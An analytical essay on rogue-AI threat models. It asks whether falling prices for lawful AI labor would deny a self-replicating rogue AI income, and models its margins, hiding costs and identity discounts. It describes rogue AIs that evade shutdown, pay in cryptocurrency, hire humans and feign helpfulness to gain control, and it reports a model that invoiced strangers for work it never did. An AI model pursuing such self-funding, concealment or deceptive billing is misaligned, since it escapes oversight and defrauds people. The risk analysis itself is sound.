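# Would cheap, legitimate AI labor leave a rogue AI with little to earn?

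## The question and the argument in brief

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator. In several accounts of the danger, such a system supports itself by working. It would sell programming, research or trading services over the internet and use the proceeds to rent computers and run more copies of itself. An AI that can support itself is more worrying than one that cannot, because it does not depend on a sponsor who could cut it off.

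There is an economic argument that a rogue AI would make little profit by selling its labor. If companies can lawfully sell AI labor in large amounts, competition will push the price down toward the cost of running the AI. A rogue AI would get the same low price and spend nearly all of its income on computing power. It might keep running, but it would have little money left to grow or buy influence.

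The argument concerns AI of roughly human ability. A far more capable system might invent new technologies or break into computers at will, so the going rate for ordinary labor would hardly matter to it.

### What the money would be for

Any agent with goals needs resources, and it stops making progress when they run out. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of an AI in charge of a vending machine. The AI has to control the stock already inside, and it does better if it can get more.

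Software needs compute before anything else. Compute is the computing power an AI runs on, and most users rent it by the chip-hour. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues work through what an AI would have to cover if it had no human sponsor. Their list has five items: inference (running the model itself), outside tools and software services, cloud servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The AI can fund itself when

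E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a week, and C is the sum of the five costs over the same period. Qu and colleagues have in mind agents that pursue a goal their developer chose, so a self-sovereign agent need not be rogue. The bills are much the same either way, although a rogue AI that had to hide would face some extra ones.

Once the AI earns enough above its costs, it can rent a second server and start another copy there. Qu and colleagues regard this as the step that makes such a system hard to stop, since the lineage survives as long as new copies start faster than people shut down old ones. The AI could pay for the server with cryptocurrency, which some sellers of inference and cloud computing accept. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, with no bank to ask for a human identity. *Giving AI Agents Access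 to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) therefore treats the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as practically the same as the ability to acquire resources, and evaluators who test models for self-replication have checked whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

Money also buys human help. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

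### Revenue, surplus and rent

Suppose an AI translates a technical manual for $15, which is its revenue. The job takes ten hours of running time at $1 an hour, about the operating cost that the developer MiniMax reports for its model M2.5. If compute is the only expense, the cost is $10. The surplus, the money left after the AI has paid for compute and everything else, is $5. The margin, revenue minus cost as a share of cost, is 50 percent.

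The AI's growth rate depends on its margin. If it puts every dollar back into compute and always finds more manuals to translate, a 50 percent margin multiplies its stake about 58-fold in ten rounds of work. If other companies offer the same translation using the same ten hours of compute, and undercut one another until the price is $10.20, the margin falls to 2 percent and ten rounds turn $10 into about $12.20. The price can fall further, because lawful sellers making 2 percent every ten hours have good reason to run more copies until the price covers only the compute and an ordinary return on $10 for ten hours. At 10 percent a year, that return is about a tenth of a cent.

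Rent is income above the minimum needed to keep a seller in the market. At the original price, almost all of the $5 was rent, because few sellers could do the job. If only one AI could read the manual's language, the rent would last.

A rogue AI that only breaks even meets the condition that Qu and colleagues set, and it can keep running for as long as the work lasts. Cheap legitimate labor would take away the money it needs to grow but would not shut it down.

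Two experiments from 2026 provide real figures, though for AIs that people had openly put to work. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents that started with a balance of $600 and had to earn their own running costs. None earned enough before the money ran out, so the researchers kept them going on an allowance of $15 a day. In about the twelfth week, a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had compiled. This was the first income any of the agents had earned unprompted.

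The test in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) was much shorter, at 72 hours. Seven leading models each got $300, a computer, and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue, used about $2,800 of inference, and spent another $360, for a loss of roughly $3,160. One model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, but Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

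These losses are weak evidence for the argument about prices, because competition from cheaper AI does not seem to have caused them. Masumori and colleagues say the losses occurred because the agents were poor at finding profitable work for themselves and because the internet gives an AI almost no way to earn, since websites require phone numbers and proof of humanity. Both obstacles could shrink. The OpenLife agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. They also had only three days to build a business, and almost every model spent most of that time idle.

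### Earning in earlier threat models

Earning money plays a large part in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky asks whether AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if they worked together. On his assumptions, the computers that trained the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies would have the skills of scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders, and could use their income to buy or rent more hardware and run more copies. They could also acquire property and servers safe from shutdown, with human allies renting on their behalf.

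Karnofsky's post does not consider how several hundred million new engineers and traders would affect pay in those jobs. He describes each AI as able to earn a lot compared with the average human, but that is what such skills earn when they are scarce. In the post's other scenario, people keep human-level AI rare. A single AI could then hack into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some human helpers and start making money, with "little competition for things like server space". It would earn well because few lawful AIs would be selling the same thing. The cheap-labor argument's only bearing on that scenario is the prediction that human-level AI will not stay rare.

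METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the steps by which rogue AIs could multiply in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). One step is earning money to pay for compute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that draws on METR's work, adds a selection effect, in which copies that make money more efficiently would tend to replace the rest.

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, considered a rogue AI that sells an asset rather than its labor. They imagined an AI, Alice, that escapes from the company that spent a trillion dollars creating it. Alice could sell its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a competitor. Xu and Shulman estimated that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to that competitor, though their stated assumptions multiply out to only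 $750 billion at the top end. The price would depend on how hard it was to get a comparable model elsewhere. Cheap AI labor might well coincide with a glut of comparable models, but the glut would be the cause of any fall in Alice's price.

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described a strategy that needs no income. He suggested as a starting point that an AI bent on takeover should do nothing suspicious, be as helpful as possible and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. A rogue AI inside an AI company could also run on the company's compute without paying for it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk of such rogue deployments for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Falling prices for AI work would not hinder an AI on either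 path.

### The five premises

The argument is an inference from labor economics. A close relative of it appears in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on how people might lose influence to AI. Even if AIs earn wages, the notes suggest, those wages may sink to subsistence level because the world can quickly make more compute, and human owners of capital would then take most of the income. That passage concerns AIs in the ordinary economy. For a rogue AI the reasoning needs five premises:

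1. Legitimate AI labor, meaning work by AI systems that their developers and the law allow onto the market, becomes abundant. "How far real markets have moved" tests this.
2. Competition pushes the price of that labor down to about the cost of the compute. "Why the price of AI work would fall toward the cost of compute" sets out the economics, and "Whether AI sellers would really compete prices down" takes up the doubts.
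3. A rogue AI has no lasting cost advantage over lawful sellers. "What a rogue AI would keep from each sale" compares their costs.
4. It cannot escape to better-paid markets. "Niche markets and trading as sources of higher margins" and "Illicit work and theft" look for exceptions.
5. What it earns before prices fall is small. "How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards" examines the timing.

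If all five hold, selling work yields a rogue AI little surplus.

The premise about prices has the most theory behind it. Wages can fall until they barely cover the cost of sustaining the worker, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that this cost is probably lower for an AI than for a human. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* contrasts two intuitions about price. AI labor might command high prices because it is so valuable, or low prices because it is in effect a manufactured good, and manufacturers can always make more. The argument requires prices to be low before a rogue AI has made its money.

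The answer depends largely on whether prices fall along with costs. Qu and colleagues expect cheaper compute and more efficient models to widen the range of work that a self-funding AI could profit from. That would happen if customers kept paying the old rates. But if competition passes each saving on to customers, the AI's revenue falls with its costs and its profit stays the same. Qu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they expect self-sovereign agents to push down pay for standardized digital tasks, particularly remote software work.

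Their stronger reply is that an AI needs to be profitable only in one narrow field, or only occasionally. This seems right, and it makes the premises about better-paid markets and early earnings much harder to defend than the one about prices. Even if ordinary work is almost worthless, the conclusion fails if a rogue AI finds one lucrative product or service and can sell enough of it. Qu and colleagues mention crime as a candidate, because an agent that optimizes for steady revenue may find that illegal or gray-market business pays far better than honest work.

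Another doubt is that some ordinary companies grow large even in industries where prices are close to costs, usually because they have lower costs than their rivals, a product that nobody can copy, or investors who are willing to wait. Under the premises, a rogue AI would have neither lower costs nor a special product. Investors are harder to rule out, because a human ally with money could pay for the expansion of an AI that only breaks even. But the AI would then be growing on the ally's capital, and the price of its labor would no longer limit its growth.

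## Why the price of AI work would fall toward the cost of compute

Good contract lawyers are expensive partly because training takes years, so the number of lawyers barely rises when fees do. If software had the same skill, sellers could add copies until the fee barely covered the cost of compute, as in the earlier translation example. Economists have studied this mostly for its effect on human wages, but the same reasoning applies to the price a rogue AI could charge.

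### Copyable workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined uploads, which are computer simulations of individual human brains. One upload is a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having more people like herself around, so she considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether a contract lawyer's wages, plus interest on any savings, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she may agree even to a copy that starts life in debt for its own computer. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers wages a little, and she keeps agreeing until wages fall to her minimum.

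Many uploads might refuse such offers, but a single willing lawyer could be copied enough times to fill the market. Hanson therefore expected wages for contract lawyers to fall quickly to about the lowest wage that any copyable lawyer would accept, and copies of that lawyer to make up a large share of all contract lawyers. A company that sells AI work does not have to offer its copies a standard of living, so the lowest price it would accept is roughly the cost of running them.

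Hanson gave a fuller list of costs in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a type of job would cover the rent on enough hardware to run one brain, the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive sellers to compete. A training cost of $10 million would add $1,000 per copy if there were 10,000 copies, and $10 if there were a million. A rogue AI that had not paid for its own training might keep that amount, which matters for the comparison in "What a rogue AI would keep from each sale". The extra needed to attract a second seller could be large, and Hanson also thought that groups of copies might limit their own numbers. "Whether AI sellers would really compete prices down" covers both problems.

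Wages have risen for two centuries while machines replaced workers, so anyone who predicts that wages will fall has to explain what would change. Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* offers an explanation. A computer competes with the person whose job it takes, but it makes people in all the other jobs more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and wages rise with the economy. Once they are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages fall with the price of computers.

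In the simplest version of Hanson's model, a worker whom a computer could replace earns

wage = P × (i + d)

where P is the purchase price of the computer, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices are falling. The owner of a computer has to earn interest on the money spent and also make up for the machine's loss of value. Suppose the computer costs $10,000, interest is 5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed. Then d is about 35 percent a year and the wage is about $4,000 a year. Two years later the same computer costs $5,000 and the wage is about $2,000. Hanson allowed one exception, which is that wages could keep rising if the owners of capital placed a high value on services that only humans can provide.

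### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examined the turning point more closely. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine would need to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes almost none, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a great deal. Both people and machines can do the tasks up to a frontier, which advances as technology improves, and only people can do the rest. Finished goods require all the tasks, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable.

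Call the share of tasks behind the frontier Φ. The economy has K units of capital, which here includes computers, and L units of labor, and one unit of either does the same amount of an automatable task. At first, firms spread the capital over the automatable tasks, giving K/Φ to each, and the people over the rest, giving L/(1 − Φ) to each. People earn more than capital as long as they are spread more thinly. Their advantage ends when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

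Φ = K / (K + L)

If there are ten units of capital for every unit of labor, that point comes when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 percent. Beyond it, there are more people than the human-only tasks can usefully employ, so some go back to work that machines also do, where a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. People in the human-only tasks earn no more than that, because other workers would move into those tasks if they paid more.

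On the way to this point, automation first raises wages, because abundant capital takes over some tasks and makes the rest more valuable. Later it lowers them by crowding people into too few tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per unit of labor, wages climbed steeply until machines could do about 80 percent of tasks and then dropped by about 85 percent. In a simulation where full automation took 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before automation was complete. When it took five years, wages collapsed after about three.

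The economist Philip Trammell has objected to how Korinek and Suh calculate the level at which wages would settle. They hold one parameter of the production function fixed while making capital and labor perfect substitutes, and Trammell points out that an equally reasonable choice of what to hold fixed could give a very different wage. The 85 percent drop therefore deserves little weight. The more secure result is that a worker ends up earning as much as the capital that could do the same job.

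Wages can also recover. Korinek and Suh simulated a burst of automation that left a long tail of difficult tasks to people, and after about nine years enough capital had accumulated for labor to become scarce again. If the tail is thick enough, wages may rise forever. This helps people who can do tasks that machines cannot, but lawful AI can do most of the tasks that a rogue AI of ordinary ability can do.

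### The formula

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derived the price of work directly from the price of compute. He assumes that AGI exists in the sense that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work. For physical jobs, "compute" also includes the energy that computers use to run machinery. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute devoted to the job, and α is the compute requirement, the amount of compute an AI uses to complete one unit of the work. If translating a manual takes ten hours of compute, then two manuals translated by people and 30 hours of compute make five manuals.

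Let A be the value of what one more hour of compute would produce in its best use anywhere in the economy. In a competitive market, an hour of compute also rents for A, because no one would pay more and customers would bid up any lower price. The α hours needed for one unit of work therefore cost A × α.

No buyer will pay a person more than A × α for the work, because the buyer could rent the compute instead. The price can be lower, but only if no compute is doing the job. An owner who can get A for an hour elsewhere will not supply it for less. So for any work that AI actually does,

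price = A × α

and for work that only people do, the price is below A × α.

Restrepo also shows which work AI would end up doing. Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit. Energy production and science are possible examples. Suppose AI did half of the bottleneck jobs and people did the other half. As compute grew, output from the AI's half would keep growing while output from the human half stayed fixed. The human half would become so valuable that moving compute into it would be profitable. In the long run, AI therefore does at least some of every bottleneck job, and the formula holds for all of them.

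For example, a human translator takes 20 hours to translate the manual from the first section, while an AI uses ten hours of compute.

| Price of an hour of compute (A) | Hours of compute per manual (α) | Price of a translation | Human translator's hourly pay | AI's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | $10 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $80 | 10 | $800 | $40 | $0 |
| $80 | 5 | $400 | $20 | $0 |

The second row might describe a world in which drug companies want every chip they can get. Translation becomes expensive, and a human translator keeps the $800 for translating the manual because he doesn't need to rent chips to do the work. An AI that translates the same manual also receives $800 but owes all of it to the owner of the chips. A theory can therefore predict fairly good wages for humans and still imply that a rogue AI would be left with nothing.

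In the third row, better software has halved the compute needed for the job. An AI that still needs ten hours would pay $800 for compute and receive $400, so a rogue AI running on old software could lose money on every job.

The derivation relies on competition. Restrepo assumes that the suppliers of labor and compute receive exactly what they add to output, so no seller charges a markup. The derivation also assumes that whoever uses compute rents it at the going rate.

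### Expensive compute and who owns it

The price of AI work could fall to the cost of compute and still be high. In the formula, A is the value of compute in its best use, and if that use is very valuable, so is an hour of compute. Trammell makes the same point about a robot that can do a person's job for one kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can now produce that much, power companies may be able to charge a great deal for it.

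Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1 percent of the workforce moved to a zone without AI, they could produce whatever they produced before. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses its workers and compute to produce as much as possible, so the move can't raise output. Particular workers can still lose badly, because pay for a skill drops at once to A × α when AI becomes able to do the last task that only that skill could do.

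In this model, total wages do not fall, but labor's share of income goes to zero because the amount of human work is fixed while compute keeps growing. Restrepo compares the two by treating brains as computers. Eight billion people at 10^18 operations per second each, the top of the range Restrepo cites, come to 8 × 10^27 operations per second. By one estimate, the world's computing capacity could eventually grow to 10^54. Human work would then be less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and almost all income would go to the owners of compute.

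Wages can rise while labor's share of income falls, even well short of such extremes. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between labor and AI when relative prices change. More AI reduces labor's share if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

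The shift of income toward owners matters for a rogue AI, because an AI that owned its chips would receive A for every hour they ran. This would be a return on property, and the AI would earn the same by renting the chips to someone else. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns about 40 percent a year after depreciation once labor is no longer scarce, while the economy grows at 18 percent. At 40 percent, compounded continuously, $1,000 takes about 17 years to become $1 million. These are illustrative settings and not forecasts, but an AI that saved everything would slowly gain on the rest of the economy, because other owners spend part of their income. Under the formula, the AI can profit only from what it owns, so its starting capital becomes very important.

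### Comparative advantage

A common reply to predictions of falling wages is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. David Ricardo argued in the early 19th century that two countries gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on the goods it gives up the least to make. Similarly, AI could concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to people.

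Restrepo accepts that there are gains from trade but not that AI would stay out of the essential jobs. In Ricardo's theory, a country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods instead of specializing, and its costs set their relative price. With enough compute, AI is in the large country's position, so its costs determine the price of human work.

Even where people do specialize, the theory of comparative advantage predicts little about their pay. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI article on subsistence wages, notes that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, observed that the theory explains who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* draws a comparison with horses, which people still keep for entertainment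 but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives a better reason for optimism about people. Engines beat horses by about the same factor at every task, which made the two nearly perfect substitutes, but AI's advantage over people varies much more between tasks. If one AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, an extra human economist frees enough AI time to do the work of 500 engineers. Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, as farmers do when they drive tractors, and that the humans who own AI will spend some of their gains on things other humans make. He concedes that pay could still fall if human products became so plentiful that their prices dropped faster than productivity rose.

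Tabarrok's argument doesn't help a rogue AI much. Comparative advantage depends on differences between producers, and a rogue copy of a widely sold model is a nearly perfect substitute for the lawful copies. To benefit, it would have to be good at something other AIs on the market are relatively bad at.

### Work not worth automating

Restrepo's formula caps the price of all work, but AI may not do all of it. The economy can grow without more of what he calls supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, live performance and perhaps academic economics. There may be so many people willing to do this work that it never pays to use compute instead. Fortune (2026) summarized the idea as most of what people do for a living not being important enough to bother replacing. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be automated.

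Lawful AI stays out of this market because the pay is too low to cover the compute, so a rogue AI couldn't profit there either. If an evening of live music would take $100 of compute and a human musician charges $40, an AI that took the job at that price would lose $60.

People still do some other work that AI could do, because AI is too expensive. In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It found that employing people for these tasks would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. They also doubt that compute can replace people in work that is valued because a human does it, as in sport.

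Physical work may take the longest to automate. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) notes that movement and perception, which people find easy, can require far more computation than mathematics or logic. In the model, if some essential physical job can never be automated, labor keeps a fixed share of income even as compute grows without limit, but if the job merely requires a lot of compute, labor's share eventually falls to zero. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

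Those dates are not reliable. The example starts with 10^22 operations per year, but Bara's introduction gives world capacity as 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second. With that correction, there would be enough compute for the cognitive work immediately and for the physical work in about six years. Cognitive work still comes first, which is bad for a rogue AI without a body because the price falls first for the online work it could most easily sell.

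### While compute is scarce

Automating a job takes chips as well as know-how. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If an AI needed as much computing power as a brain, all the computers in the world could run only 1,000 to 100,000 such AIs. AI models may need far less than a brain does for the same work, but chips could still run short.

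Korinek and Suh describe what happens if AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of jobs before anyone has built the computers for it. At first, people go on doing the jobs at their old wages, and the first chips earn as much as the workers they replace. As more chips come into use, wages and the return on chips fall together. Once no people are left in those jobs, wages start to recover elsewhere in the economy, while the return on chips keeps falling until it matches the return on other capital. Korinek and Suh think this adjustment could take a long time.

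During the shortage AI work is expensive, but so is compute. An AI that rents chips at the current price gains nothing from the high price of its work, and the owners of chips gain a lot. It could do well only if it had bought chips, or signed a long lease, before their price went up. ("How far real markets have moved" gives actual rental prices.)

The build-up of compute might also slow down. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, and they expect components to become increasingly difficult to shrink. Better algorithms can make up for some of this. Thompson and colleagues note that between 2014 and 2023, improved algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. In the formula,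 cheaper hardware would lower A and better algorithms would lower α. The figure for algorithms is for training models, not running them, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly α could fall.

A shortage of capable AI could make a rogue AI rich, whereas a shortage of chips does little for one that rents them. If lawful AI cannot yet do a job, people with the right skill can charge more than A × α, since buyers have no alternative. Restrepo shows that this premium disappears as soon as AI can do the last of the tasks that need the skill. A rogue AI that learned to do the job before lawful AI did could collect the premium until then. Suppose people charge $1,000 to translate a manual in a rare language, and the rogue AI can do it with $10 of compute. It would keep up to $990 per manual until a lawful rival appeared. The section "How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards"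 discusses how long such a lead might last.

### The dispute over subsistence wages

The most prominent dispute is over whether wages would fall in absolute terms. Barnett argues they could drop below what a person needs to live on, and puts the chance at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

The argument rests on diminishing returns. In a standard model, output is

Y = T × L^a × K^b

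where T is the level of technology, L is labor including AI, and K is other capital such as factories and roads. The wage is what one more worker adds. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60 percent, because there are too many workers for the available equipment. If the equipment also grows tenfold, the wage returns to where it began.

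The wage does not fully recover if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If b is only 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1, a tenfold increase in workers and equipment leaves the wage about 21 percent lower. Barnett expects new technology to outweigh this effect for many years but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year, it would be about 10^129 times higher after 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. When innovation slows, adding AI workers lowers wages, and an AI can survive on less than a person can.

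Trammell agrees that scarce resources could have this effect but thinks it is weak at present, because only a small share of output goes to natural resources. Without this effect, adding robots is much like adding people, and a larger population does not lower wages if the stock of equipment keeps pace. Wages could also fall if investors moved their money from tools for human workers to machines that work alone. Barnett replied that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly those in the Epoch AI article. He and Trammell differ mainly on how likely those conditions are.

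Scarce resources are also the weak point in Restrepo's claim that workers as a group cannot lose. Restrepo acknowledges that the zone without AI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as another possible limit. They also question Restrepo's choice to compare full automation with no automation at all, since workers could be better off than they would be without automation but worse off than they are today.

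In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, economist Seth Benzell objected that people who left the AI economy to live off the forest might find that AI had already taken the wood. Investors might also stop paying for the equipment and training that make people productive. Benzell still saw about a 70 percent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI, and his fellow economist Andrey Fradkin put it nearer 80 percent.

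A rogue AI's surplus depends much less on who is right. If land became so scarce that an hour of any work bought half as much food, the AI's revenue and its compute bill would both be affected, and competition would still keep them close to each other. The surplus depends more on the price of the particular work the AI sells. Trammell points out that expanding one industry while the others stay the same size usually lowers the price of what it produces and raises the cost of what it uses. If lawful AI greatly increases the supply of translation, translators will earn less per manual even if the average wage is rising.

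## What a rogue AI would keep from each sale

If AI labor sells for the cost of the compute it uses, a lawful AI seller only breaks even, and a rogue AI in the same market would probably do worse. Customers may pay it less because it cannot prove its identity, and it may pay more to rent compute because it has to avoid attention. However, it might run on better software than its competitors, or on computers that someone else pays for.

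### The accounts for one job

Lawful sellers use α hours of compute for a job, and the rogue AI uses β hours. The identity discount, d, is the cut in price that the rogue AI accepts because it cannot offer a verified identity or an enforceable contract. The hiding cost, t, is the extra it pays for compute and services because it must avoid detection. If an hour of compute rents for A, the rogue AI receives (1 − d) × A × α for the job and pays (1 + t) × A × β. Its margin is therefore

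margin = (1 − d)α / ((1 + t)β) − 1

This is only an illustration. It adds two handicaps to Restrepo's formula, and nobody knows the true values of d and t for a rogue AI.

In the translation example, compute costs $1 an hour and everyone needs ten hours of it per manual. With a discount of 10 percent and a hiding cost of 20 percent, the rogue AI receives $9 per manual but spends $12, a loss of 25 percent of what it spent. The price of compute cancels out of the formula, so the loss would still be 25 percent if compute cost $80 an hour.

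The AI breaks even when

α/β = (1 + t) / (1 − d)

which is 1.33 in this example. Lawful sellers would have to use a third more compute than the rogue AI does. Put the other way round, the rogue AI would have to translate the manual in 7.5 hours, a quarter less than their ten.

| Rogue AI's hours (β) | Identity discount (d) | Hiding cost (t) | Revenue | Compute bill | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
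| 10 | 0% | 0% | $10.00 | $10.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 2% | 3% | $9.80 | $10.30 | −5% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | $9.00 | $12.00 | −25% |
| 12.5 | 10% | 20% | $9.00 | $15.00 | −40% |
| 7.5 | 10% | 20% | $9.00 | $9.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | $9.00 | $6.00 | 50% |

If prices fall to cost, then unless a rogue AI is more efficient than its rivals, even a small handicap would make it lose money on every job instead of breaking even. It would need some other income to survive, which makes the cheap-labor argument stronger than it first appeared.

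This result depends heavily on the assumption about prices, though. If lawful sellers charged a markup of a third, an equally efficient rogue AI with the same handicaps would break even. The section "Whether AI sellers would really compete prices down" covers how likely such a markup is.

### What an unknown seller loses

Human freelancers who are new to a platform have a similar problem. Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, analyzed about 2.7 million bids for 83,210 programming jobs on Freelancer.com. Employers were willing to pay 22 to 24 percent more for a worker with five good reviews than for one with none, which is equivalent to a discount of 18 or 19 percent for the newcomer. Roughly half of the premium was for skills that workers gain through experience, and the rest was for higher expected quality. If customers assume that software does not learn on the job, only the premium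 for expected quality applies, and the discount is about 7 to 11 percent.

A field experiment points to a similar figure. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, created four fictitious freelancers, two with good work histories and two with none, and sent applications from all four to 703 jobs, mostly simple data entry. Some applications asked for the full advertised budget and others for 80 percent of it. Employers replied to 5.26 percent of the full-price applications from established freelancers and 3.41 percent of those from newcomers. When newcomers asked for 20 percent less, their reply rate was also 5.26 percent. The exact match is luck, but a price cut of around 20 percent seems to have made up for the missing history.

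The formula leaves out the cost of finding customers. The platform charged $1.20 to $1.65 per application. At a reply rate of 5.26 percent, getting one reply takes about 19 applications and costs $23 to $31, so selling $10 translations this way would lose money.

A low first price can be a good investment for a person. Cui estimates that a typical new worker's first reviewed job adds $107 to that worker's later earnings, about half the average payment for a job. A rogue AI could build a reputation the same way, but it would lose the whole investment if the platform closed its account, so its discount might last much longer than a newcomer's usually does.

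A missing identity is a more serious problem than a missing reputation because the seller may not get paid at all, which makes the identity discount effectively 100 percent. Under the European Union's DAC7 rules, platforms collect details such as the seller's financial account number for the tax authorities. If a seller ignores two reminders and another 60 days pass, the platform must either close the account and block re-registration or withhold the seller's money, according to Taylor Wessing's *OECD model reporting rules for digital platforms DAC7 EU and UK implementation* (2023). The rules cover personal services as well as goods, according to *EU Directive on Administrative Cooperation (DAC7) for Digital Platforms* from the Dutch tax authority, Belastingdienst.

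A seller who cannot go to court also has to worry about dishonest customers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, customers can refuse to pay and still keep the work. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports an experiment there in which working only for good employers raised wages by 40 percent. A rogue AI could also choose its customers carefully, and newcomers do not seem to be limited to bad ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that highly rated employers responded better to cheap bids from newcomers than poorly rated ones did.

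The discount may grow as lawful AI agents become easier to identify. An anonymous agent doesn't stand out if most agents on the market are anonymous. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on agent identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the project's main question as how organizations should identify and control agents that can enter their systems and act with little supervision. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST was still working out its next steps in November 2026, when Galluzzo described them at an industry conference in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project covers agents inside organizations rather than freelance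 sellers, but a company that can verify its own agents may come to expect the same of its suppliers.

### What hiding adds to the compute bill

Part of the hiding cost comes from the risk of a sudden shutdown, which makes long contracts unattractive. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives October 2025 prices for an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, of $2.20 to $3.00 on demand and $1.45 to $1.95 on a one-year contract. At the midpoints, renting on demand cost about 53 percent more. Lawful sellers sometimes rent on demand too, so not all of this gap would put a rogue AI at a disadvantage to them, but a hiding cost of 20 percent looks modest by comparison.

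A long contract would create a different risk. One-year contracts typically require a quarter of the price in advance. If the supplier discovered the AI after one month, cut it off and kept the deposit, the AI would have paid for three months of compute and used one, so the compute it used would have cost three times the contract price.

Shortages make renting chips harder for a customer who cannot answer a supplier's questions. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand chips sold out in early 2026, and that suppliers could choose among customers and insist on larger deposits. A supplier with a waiting list has little reason to accept a suspicious renter, even one who offers to pay extra.

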